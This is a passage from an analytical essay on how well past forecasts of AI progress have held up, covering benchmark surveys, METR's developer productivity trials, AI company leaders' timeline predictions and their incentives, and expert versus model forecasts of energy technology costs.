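Time horizons are also an uneven measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who correctly extended the trend up to 30 minutes might have been wrong about the next tenfold increase.

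It can also be hard to judge whether a forecast event has happened when the test compares AI with people. LEAP asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark made of forecasting questions. The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems probably match them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

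These early checks make LEAP look worse than it may turn out to be. A fast advance can show in 2026 that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but a forecast that was too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. The first errors to appear will therefore nearly always be underestimates. The forecasts for 2026 and the XPT's questions about 2024 don't have this problem.

### Capability and use in 2025

One survey with a fixed deadline asked about both what AI could do and how people would respond to it. At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. The organisers recruited them mostly through social media and a newsletter. Many were early in careers in AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

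| Measure | At the time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
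| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than the XPT's participants had, though they only had to forecast a year ahead, and a new OpenAI model, o3, had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. They made their worst errors on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, and on public concern, which they overestimated about threefold.

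People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so long-run views again had little connection with short-run accuracy. Someone may expect AI to do very well on tests and still think that test results are little help in predicting when it will replace human workers.

Other forecasters made similar errors. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, was more accurate about revenue. It predicted that OpenAI would be earning at a rate of $18 billion a year, and the actual rate was about $20 billion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But the scenario overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research.

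Forecasters also underestimated how much AI could help people do dangerous biology. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI connects this with a 2025 biosecurity study by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which both superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated the help AI could give.

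### The developer trial

The most striking overestimate concerned software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. The table shows how everyone expected AI to change the time a task took:

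| Forecaster | Change in time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| The developers, beforehand | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The economists and machine-learning experts gave almost the same answer despite their different training. They had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn at least $50 for an accurate forecast. The developers had direct experience of both the projects and the tools, but they still wrongly believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. They otherwise knew their own work well, since their estimates of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

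The trial covered only developers working on large, complicated projects they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues think that AI could still have helped a good deal on small or unfamiliar ones. The result is also uncertain because only 16 people took part. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI, but even the lower end is far from the experts' forecasts.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The earlier trial had estimated that AI slowed developers down, but the estimates METR (2026) published the following February pointed to a speedup. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

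METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Developers who relied most on AI often refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that time is also hard to measure when a developer has several AI agents working at once.

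METR later avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. Each was randomly assigned a model and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that participants using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design can't show how much AI helps compared with working without it, but the results show that the benefit can grow quickly.

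The experts who predicted a 38% saving were wrong about early 2025, but their figure may be about right, or too low, for later tools. Forecasters who had just read about impressive benchmark scores may have assumed that the benefits would come immediately. Hinton made a similar error about radiologists, though the delay was much longer.

Since 2021, AI has mostly done better on tests than forecasters expected. Forecasts about its use have erred in both directions. People underestimated revenue, but overestimated public concern and how much AI would help experienced programmers. A group that corrected its benchmark forecasts by expecting everything to happen sooner would probably have done worse on some of the questions about use.

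### How many independent events there are

The record contains fewer independent tests than questions because many of the questions depend on the same few developments. Steinhardt's contest and the XPT both included questions on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Better language models drove all four of the XPT's AI surprises, and further progress in mathematics and programming explains most of LEAP's. A forecaster who expected language models to improve quickly would have been right about nearly all of these questions.

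The XPT's figures show how much this matters. For each result, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly it favours the experts:

| Result | Ratio |
|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4 ÷ 9.3 = 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25.0 ÷ 7.2 = 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5 ÷ 20.1 = 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6 ÷ 2.3 = 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect the same surprise about language models, the combined ratio is closer to that of a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1. The right ratio is probably between these estimates, but nearer the lower one.

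The XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists resolves in 2030. Domain experts gave a 9% chance that he will, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91), which is almost no evidence.

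## Whether AI developers should be counted as experts on AI's future

Developers of the most advanced AI systems expect them to transform the world much sooner than most other experts do. Murphy and colleagues found that company leaders had predicted AI would reach or exceed human level between 2026 and 2029. The median answers in LEAP's 2026 survey imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Developers' forecasts deserve extra weight if they reflect knowledge others lack, and less if they reflect optimism about the developers' own products.

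### What developers know

Developers see new models before anyone else, know how their companies train them, and help decide what happens next. Each could be a reason to trust their forecasts.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's Chinese report on the charts, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that another unreleased system, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

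Staff at AI developers who use unreleased models can know things about the state of AI months before the public does. This helps them a lot in forecasting next year's benchmark scores, but only a little in forecasting AI in 2040, which depends mostly on models that nobody has built yet.

Developers also know how much computing power their models took to train. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the same day that outsiders generally overestimated how much the company used. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN worried that agreements to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters would be harder to enforce than people had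 thought. A reader replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest ones may have used more.

Wrong estimates of computing power can distort forecasts, because forecasters often divide progress into two parts:

effective compute = operations used × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose a new model performs as well as one that would have needed 10²⁸ operations to train three years earlier. An outsider who thinks the new model used 5 × 10²⁶ operations will conclude that algorithms have become 20 times as efficient, or about 2.7 times a year. If the model actually used 10²⁶, the gain is 100 times, or about 4.6 times a year. The outsider would then expect a shortage of chips to slow AI more than it would. McCandlish also thinks that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if companies don't train much larger models.

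Another closely guarded figure is pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model compresses text before further training teaches it skills such as writing code. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Anthropic followed two weeks later. Outsiders can use such figures once they are public. Developers' private information is therefore a good reason to ask them for data, but it does not always justify adopting their predicted dates for advanced AI.

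Developers' influence over events also helps them forecast less than it might seem. A company knows before anyone else that it plans to train a much larger model, but it doesn't know its rivals' plans or what governments will do. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. A leader's forecast may also be partly a target. Gordon Moore called his own law about computer chips "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company tried to keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues warn of a similar effect in AI, where Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together invest over $300 billion a year. The companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending isn't independent evidence for those forecasts.

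### Money, selection and specialism

A company that says AGI is close may find it easier to raise money and hire talented people. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) calls such forecasts marketing, but it presents no evidence that company leaders don't believe them.

Selection can bias a company's forecasts even if everyone there is honest. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that these researchers are five times as likely as the others to join a company that is trying to build it. Their share of its staff would be

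(0.2 × 5) ÷ (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 56%

In a survey, most of the company's researchers would say they expect AGI within ten years, although none of them had learned anything there that changed their minds.

Developers also tend to be specialists. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that someone can publish AI papers by knowing one type of algorithm well, but that knowledge is little help in judging trends across the field. Developers may know even less about the work AI is supposed to take over. One LEAP panelist who doubted the leaders' dates wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Another panelist argued that as AI speeds up some kinds of work, the tasks it can't do will hold back the economy more, just as a blockage in the Suez Canal costs more when there is more shipping.

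Karnofsky compared relying on AI builders to forecast AI's future with relying on solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. Such companies "certainly have part of the picture", but forecasting is a different activity from building. The comparison is more convincing for AI's effects on society than for its abilities, since a solar company is a good source on what its panels will cost in two years.

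If private information were the main reason for the leaders' early dates, their technical staff should give early dates too. But LEAP's industry group gave much the same forecasts as its economists and academic computer scientists. This is only weak evidence against the private-information argument, because few staff from the top labs joined the panel.

### Warnings from inside the companies

Some developers also call for limits on AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for companies to slow development of the most advanced systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI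 that builds better versions of itself unsupervised.

Developers' warnings and support for regulation could be partly self-interested. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply with it. But some of the developers' statements go against their commercial interests. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply to models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported. McCandlish said that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than they do.

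A warning that harms the speaker's own interests is good evidence that the speaker means it, but much weaker evidence that the speaker is right. Someone who joined Anthropic because they expected powerful AI soon would sincerely give the same warning whether or not powerful AI was coming soon.

Interests can also favour later dates. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and might take much longer. LeCun thinks that language models can't reach that level and has proposed a different design, so he would gain if they stalled. He may, however, have proposed it because he already doubted language models. Between 2025 and 2026 Amodei postponed his predicted date for AGI, according to FutureSearch. That would be odd if he only wanted to generate excitement, though forecasters may have little choice when their predicted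 dates are about to pass.

### The leaders' record so far

The table shows forecasts by company leaders and their status in early December 2026. Murphy and colleagues collected half of the forecasts. The 2024 forecast by Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and Amodei's forecast about code come from Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). The 2023 forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comes from Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*. The forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, comes from Frontier Voices' *Predictions*, and Amodei's forecast about engineers comes from JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting*. These four are minor websites, so their paraphrases may be inexact.

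| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | November 2023 | AGI could arrive by 2025 | End of 2025 | Did not happen, but "could" is too vague to score |
| Musk | May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI will do almost all of software engineers' work in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Open |
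| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |
| Legg | 2009 onwards | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | 2028 | Open |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during President Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Open, but "could" again |
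| Hassabis | August 2025 | AGI in perhaps five to ten years | 2030–35 | Open |

Every forecast in the table that has come due was wrong. But the boldest forecasts come due first, and people remember famous failures, so the table probably makes the leaders look worse than they are. Without scoring individual forecasts, 80,000 Hours judged in 2025 that the leaders had been among the most accurate groups on recent progress, though too optimistic. It thought AGI might arrive only a few years later than they expected.

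Amodei's forecast about code shows why exact wording matters. One LEAP panelist, who took it to mean 90% of coding in the United States, called it "a fantastic dud". Intelligibberish reports that after the deadline passed, the claim became one about code at Anthropic. A forecast can be nearly right about a company where everyone uses the newest models and still be badly wrong about the rest of the world. If that happened here, Amodei's inside knowledge of what AI could do may have misled him about how fast other companies would adopt it.

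Mathematics is the clearest case where the panel was too cautious. The median LEAP expert gave only a 20% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. jessicata's list includes a much bolder forecast, a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve such a problem in 2025. That forecast was wrong, but the proof came less than eleven months after its deadline. Its Brier score was 0.36, better than the panel's 0.64. The two questions had different deadlines, but a forecast that misses its date can still be closer to the truth than a cautious one. The proof also makes Anthropic's Nobel Prize forecast look more plausible for mathematics, though not necessarily for biology.

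The panel and the leaders still disagree widely about the economy. LEAP's median expert expected US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030. That is slower than the recent trend of 6.8%, but it is hard to reconcile with unemployment of 10–20%. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AI will be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and maybe ten times faster. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave only a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution or agriculture.

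Legg's forecast is unusual because it has hardly changed, and keeping the same number for so long is a bold claim. Someone in 2009 might have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 19 years, with the same chance each year. After 17 years without AGI, the chance of its arriving in the last two would be only 7% (1 − 0.5^(2/19)). To stay at 50%, Legg must have either expected AGI near the end of the period all along or seen good evidence since 2009 that it was on schedule. The forecast is closer to LEAP's if it refers to what Legg calls minimal AGI, meaning AI that can reliably do everyday mental tasks, since LEAP's AGI has to outperform highly skilled professionals.

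In 2023, Hassabis forecast AGI in five to ten years, according to Inhumain. Two years later he gave the same range, which moved his dates two years later, though he thought the lower end was possible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of another forecaster's predictions, gives his estimate as about a 50% chance by 2030, which fits the lower end of the later range.

### The same test for other groups

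Developers aren't the only forecasters whom selection could bias. 80,000 Hours compared the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance:

| Group | When asked | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 |
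| Superforecasters in the XPT | 2022 | Late 2040s |

The three groups that gave the earliest dates are also the ones that 80,000 Hours considers most selected for interest in AI or optimism about it. This selection could explain the order of the dates, but so could knowledge, because people interested in AI learn more about it. The groups also answered at different times and used different definitions, and the XPT's superforecasters gave their dates before the release of ChatGPT.

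Selection effects apply to AI safety researchers just as they do to developers, since many of these researchers entered the field because they were already worried about AI. Their work also attracts more money and attention when danger seems close. They have no product to sell, though some work for developers.

Academic critics have reputations to protect too. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current methods, predicted that by the end of 2025 no AI system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks, which jessicata marked correct. People whose reputations depend on AI's failures can still forecast accurately, and so can people who profit from its successes. But critics outside the companies can't see unreleased models, so they may learn later than insiders that an old criticism no longer applies.

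Much of the research on AI timelines also depends on the same funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helped fund LEAP and produced many of the reports that Karnofsky used in 2021. He disclosed his role there and agreed with critics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. He still thought waiting for a mature field before acting would be a mistake, and that publicising the arguments was the best way to attract experts who could refute them.

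Groups with shared funding can still reach different answers. LEAP's forecasts were much more cautious than those of company leaders, and Murphy and colleagues said so prominently. A funder may have more influence over which questions researchers ask than over their answers. Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same mistakes even when no money passes between them.

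### Independent forecasts with inside information

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2026, recommend that "forecasting institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting". They want universities, governments, charities and international partnerships to share the work so that it doesn't depend on one institution. They also want researchers to test the most influential forecasting models by trying to break them.

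One of their examples is FrontierMath, the benchmark that LEAP used. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The arrangement gave outsiders less reason to trust the score, though it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

RAND isn't completely separate from the industry either. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of its report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Philanthropic donors also support the centre that produced it, though RAND says they have no influence over its findings.

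Independent experts usually have less information than AI developers do. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies hold the best data on how much AI speeds up AI research, such as records of who or what wrote each piece of code. They suggest that companies report these figures in a standard format to regulators or trusted evaluators.

Anthropic has begun sharing some internal information with outside evaluators. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that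 of its own risk teams. These evaluators could make forecasts without owning shares in the company or depending on it for a career, but they would still need its permission to be there and would see only one developer's models.

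## What expert forecasts of other technologies show

Many old forecasts of other technologies can now be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts of transformative AI. The best evidence comes from energy. Researchers have often asked experts to forecast the costs of solar panels and wind turbines, because governments want to know these costs before deciding which research to fund. The actual costs became known a few years later.

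Most of these studies use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from specialists. Each expert typically gives low, median and high estimates (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) of a technology's cost in a future year. Panels are usually small. The studies that Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues (2018) reviewed in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* had between 3 and 163 experts, with an average of 18. Extra experts add little after the first three or four, because specialists in one technology draw on much the same knowledge. Verdolini and colleagues therefore recommend seeking experts with different backgrounds before adding more experts.

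### Wright's law

The main alternative to asking experts is to extend the past trend in costs. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes became cheaper to make as manufacturers built more of them. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed share, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output is everything that manufacturers have made so far, not just this year's production. If *r* is the learning rate and *d* is the number of doublings, then

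cost = starting cost × (1 − *r*)^*d*

Suppose a solar panel costs $100 when manufacturers have made a million, and the learning rate is 20%. By the time they have made eight million, cumulative output has doubled three times and a panel costs $100 × 0.8³, or about $51. The next 20% fall will take another eight million panels.

Unlike Wright's law, the general form of Moore's law predicts that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, however much is produced. If cumulative output doubles every three years, the two laws can give the same forecast, and they differ only when that pace changes. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies. They used only data up to a past date to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

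Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* that the law has no firm theory behind it. Falling costs may cause output to grow, as well as result from that growth, because cheaper panels sell better. Estimates of the learning rate also depend heavily on the years and data that researchers choose. For solar panels, they range from 10% to 47%. Over three doublings, the lower rate would cut the cost by 27% and the higher one by 85%.

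Forecasting prices with Wright's law also requires forecasting production. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) estimates that battery packs become 28% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and that production has grown by 60% a year. It forecasts a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, down from about $100 in 2024. Prices would fall that far after about four doublings (0.72⁴ = 0.27), which would take about six years at 60% growth. The forecast for 2050 must therefore assume that growth slows sharply, and the learning rate can't be used to predict when.

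### Experts against models on energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those of four statistical models based on either Wright's law or Moore's law. They made the model forecasts from various past starting years, then checked both the expert and model forecasts against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

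The models' medians were closer to the true cost than the experts' medians for five of the six technologies. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges also contained the true cost much more often. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, Meng and colleagues don't conclude that models are better in general, because they could compare only a few technologies and some of the experts' ranges did contain the true cost. The same climate policies also helped several of the technologies at once, so the comparison amounts to fewer than six independent tests.

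Experts and models were both too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the true cost for five of six technologies. Published expert forecasts also overestimated battery prices, pointing to about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price that manufacturers reached 26 years earlier. Large models of the whole energy system did especially badly on solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that such models projected that solar costs would fall by an average of 2.6% a year, when they actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would fall by 23% at the projected rate and by 80% at the actual rate.

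In 2018, Verdolini and colleagues reviewed forecasts from solar experts, most of whom had answered before prices began to fall rapidly in 2010. These experts expected costs to keep falling at roughly the long-run rate. The reviewers could not tell whether the rapid fall was a lasting change that the experts had missed or a random deviation from a trend they had judged correctly.

Experts made the opposite error with nuclear power. The cost of building reactors had mostly risen, but the median expert expected the cost in 2030 to be close to that of 2010. Some experts may have thought that better research and licensing would stop the increases. Gambhir and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the fall in nuclear costs during the 2010s and underestimated the fall in offshore wind costs.

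### Which wind experts did best

Wind power has the most detailed record, because one group of researchers surveyed experts in 2015 and again in 2020. The 2015 survey had 163 respondents, about a third of those invited. The researchers also chose a smaller group of "leading experts" with help from others in the field, and 22 of them answered. They asked about the levelised cost of energy, the average cost of each unit of electricity over a wind farm's life, including the cost of building it. Berkeley Lab (2016), the American government laboratory that led the work, reported that the median expert expected this cost to fall by 24–30% by 2030 and 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm.

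Wind energy costs fell about as much in five years as experts had expected them to fall in sixteen. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, estimated that costs fell 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind between 2014 and 2019. This put costs below even the median expert's low estimate, which was supposed to have only a 10% chance of being too high.

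Wiser and colleagues had told respondents to ignore changes in interest rates and steel prices, both of which fell. Allowing for these falls closes only a small part of the gap for onshore wind, perhaps 5% of the cost. Wiser and colleagues suggest that the experts underestimated the effect of auctions, in which developers had to compete on price. Turbines also grew faster than expected. By 2019, less than a third of the way through the forecast period, they had already achieved 44–48% of the growth that the experts had forecast for 2030.

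Extending the past trend would not have predicted onshore wind costs any better than the experts did. The long-run learning rate was between 10% and 20%, but the costs of 2014–2019 imply a rate of 35–46%. For offshore wind, extending the trend would probably have been worse than the experts' forecasts, because some studies showed costs rising between 2000 and 2014. The experts correctly expected costs to start falling but badly underestimated how fast.

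Wiser and colleagues see no reason to think that expert elicitation is less accurate than other methods of forecasting wind costs. They were defending a method they had used themselves, but their figures support this conclusion for the median forecasts. Their case is weaker on uncertainty. They argue that extending a past trend would not have shown the full range of possible costs, but Meng and colleagues built models that do give ranges, and those ranges contained the true cost more often than the experts' ranges did.

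Among the 2015 respondents, the leading experts tended to be more accurate about offshore wind. For onshore wind, the more accurate respondents tended to understand whole wind farms rather than single components, and to know several regions of the world. The type of organisation they worked for made no detectable difference. The best forecasters expected lower costs than the rest and gave wider ranges on the low side.

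This is some evidence for consulting the most eminent people in a field, but it covers only 22 of them and one five-year period. When costs fall sharply, the people who expected the lowest costs will score best, whether they knew more or were just more hopeful. The XPT's domain experts expected faster progress than its superforecasters did, and they did better on AI but worse on climate technology.

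In 2020, 140 of the 645 people invited to the new survey responded, including 55 leading experts. This time the leading experts' forecasts hardly differed from the other respondents'. Forecasts of the cost in 2050 were 43–54% lower than in the 2015 survey, almost entirely because wind was already so much cheaper. Respondents expected further falls of about the same percentage as before. For onshore wind, their forecasts implied a learning rate of about 13%, which would make the previous five years an exception.

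That caution may have been sensible. The Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental organisation, reported that costs had risen moderately for solar and onshore wind projects, and that offshore wind projects had been cancelled in Britain and the United States. It blamed the cancellations partly on planners who had relied too rigidly on forecasts of falling costs. Someone who had concluded from 2015–2019 that wind experts were always too pessimistic, and adjusted the experts' forecasts to match, would have made the next few years' errors worse.

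### Academics, companies and governments

Experts' employers seem to matter more for some technologies than for others. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2017), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, combined 16 elicitations of the cost of five energy technologies in 2030. The 169 experts came from universities, companies and the public sector in Europe and the United States. Nemet and colleagues measured how unsure each expert was with

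uncertainty range = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) ÷ median

If an expert's median estimate is 10 cents per unit of energy, with a low estimate of 7 cents and a high estimate of 14, the uncertainty range is (14 − 7) ÷ 10, or 0.7.

After controlling for technology and study design, Nemet and colleagues found that academics gave ranges about 12% wider than people in industry did. Public-sector experts also gave wider ranges, but that result was less certain. Most of the difference came from answers on nuclear power. Europeans gave ranges about 12% narrower than Americans did, mainly because of their answers on biofuels.

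No group was consistently the most optimistic. In their best-case estimates, academics expected lower costs than industry experts did for nuclear power and for carbon capture at power stations, but higher costs for biofuels. Their estimates for solar power did not differ appreciably. Nemet and colleagues suggest that people judge by what they have seen. Companies in Europe and America had built many solar farms and few reactors, so academics and industry staff had probably seen similar evidence about solar power but not about nuclear power.

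How researchers asked the questions mattered more than whom they asked. Experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, mostly because their best-case cost estimates were lower. A good interviewer may get people to imagine breakthroughs they would otherwise ignore, but people who agree to a long interview may already be more open-minded.

None of this shows which group was right, because the forecasts were for 2030. Wider ranges are probably an improvement, since the experts in other elicitations gave ranges that were too narrow. But a range can also be wide because the expert knows little.

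### Hit rates and vague predictions

Other reviews cover many more technologies than the energy studies do, and their results look very inconsistent. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in a 1967 book as very likely by 2000. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked forecasts that specified a date, taken from a range of sources. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel.

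| Review | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | A panel judged the innovation good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Kott and Perconti | The technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Kahn and Wiener were clearly too optimistic. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, at least 80 of the innovations should have arrived, but fewer than 50 did.

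Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as real if, by 2020, a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in even experimental use in any technologically developed country. If someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain drone in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast entirely true. Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong, because the drone appeared 15 years before the predicted date and their rule allows a difference of only 7.2 years (0.3 × 24).

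Vague predictions create a further problem, because the reviewer has to decide what they meant. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess, such as one about the growing role of information. This probably lowered the hit rate, since almost any outcome would have made those statements true. They also removed qualifications, scoring a statement that a technology might be possible by 2020 given enough research as a prediction that it would be available by then. An author who had expressed reasonable doubt could therefore be marked down as if they had been certain.

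Partial credit can raise the measured accuracy of forecasts. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt able to judge on a scale from 0 to 1, and Kott and Perconti settled the disagreements. Counting scores of 0.5 or higher as correct gives an accuracy of 81%, while counting only scores above 0.5 gives 73%. Kott and Perconti also calculated that 89% of the forecasts pointed to promising areas of research, but a forecast can meet that standard even if the technology never arrives.

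Fye and colleagues also had to interpret many forecasts to extract an event and a date. They found that government documents needed more interpretation than other sources but were about equally accurate, so vagueness does not seem to have helped those forecasters much. Of the nine forecast features they examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Wrong dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

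A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 study of mental health care that predicted which of 18 developments would occur within thirty years, and got 13 right. That is 72%, but someone tossing a coin for each would do at least as well about 5% of the time. These reviews also don't count the important technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it didn't foresee.

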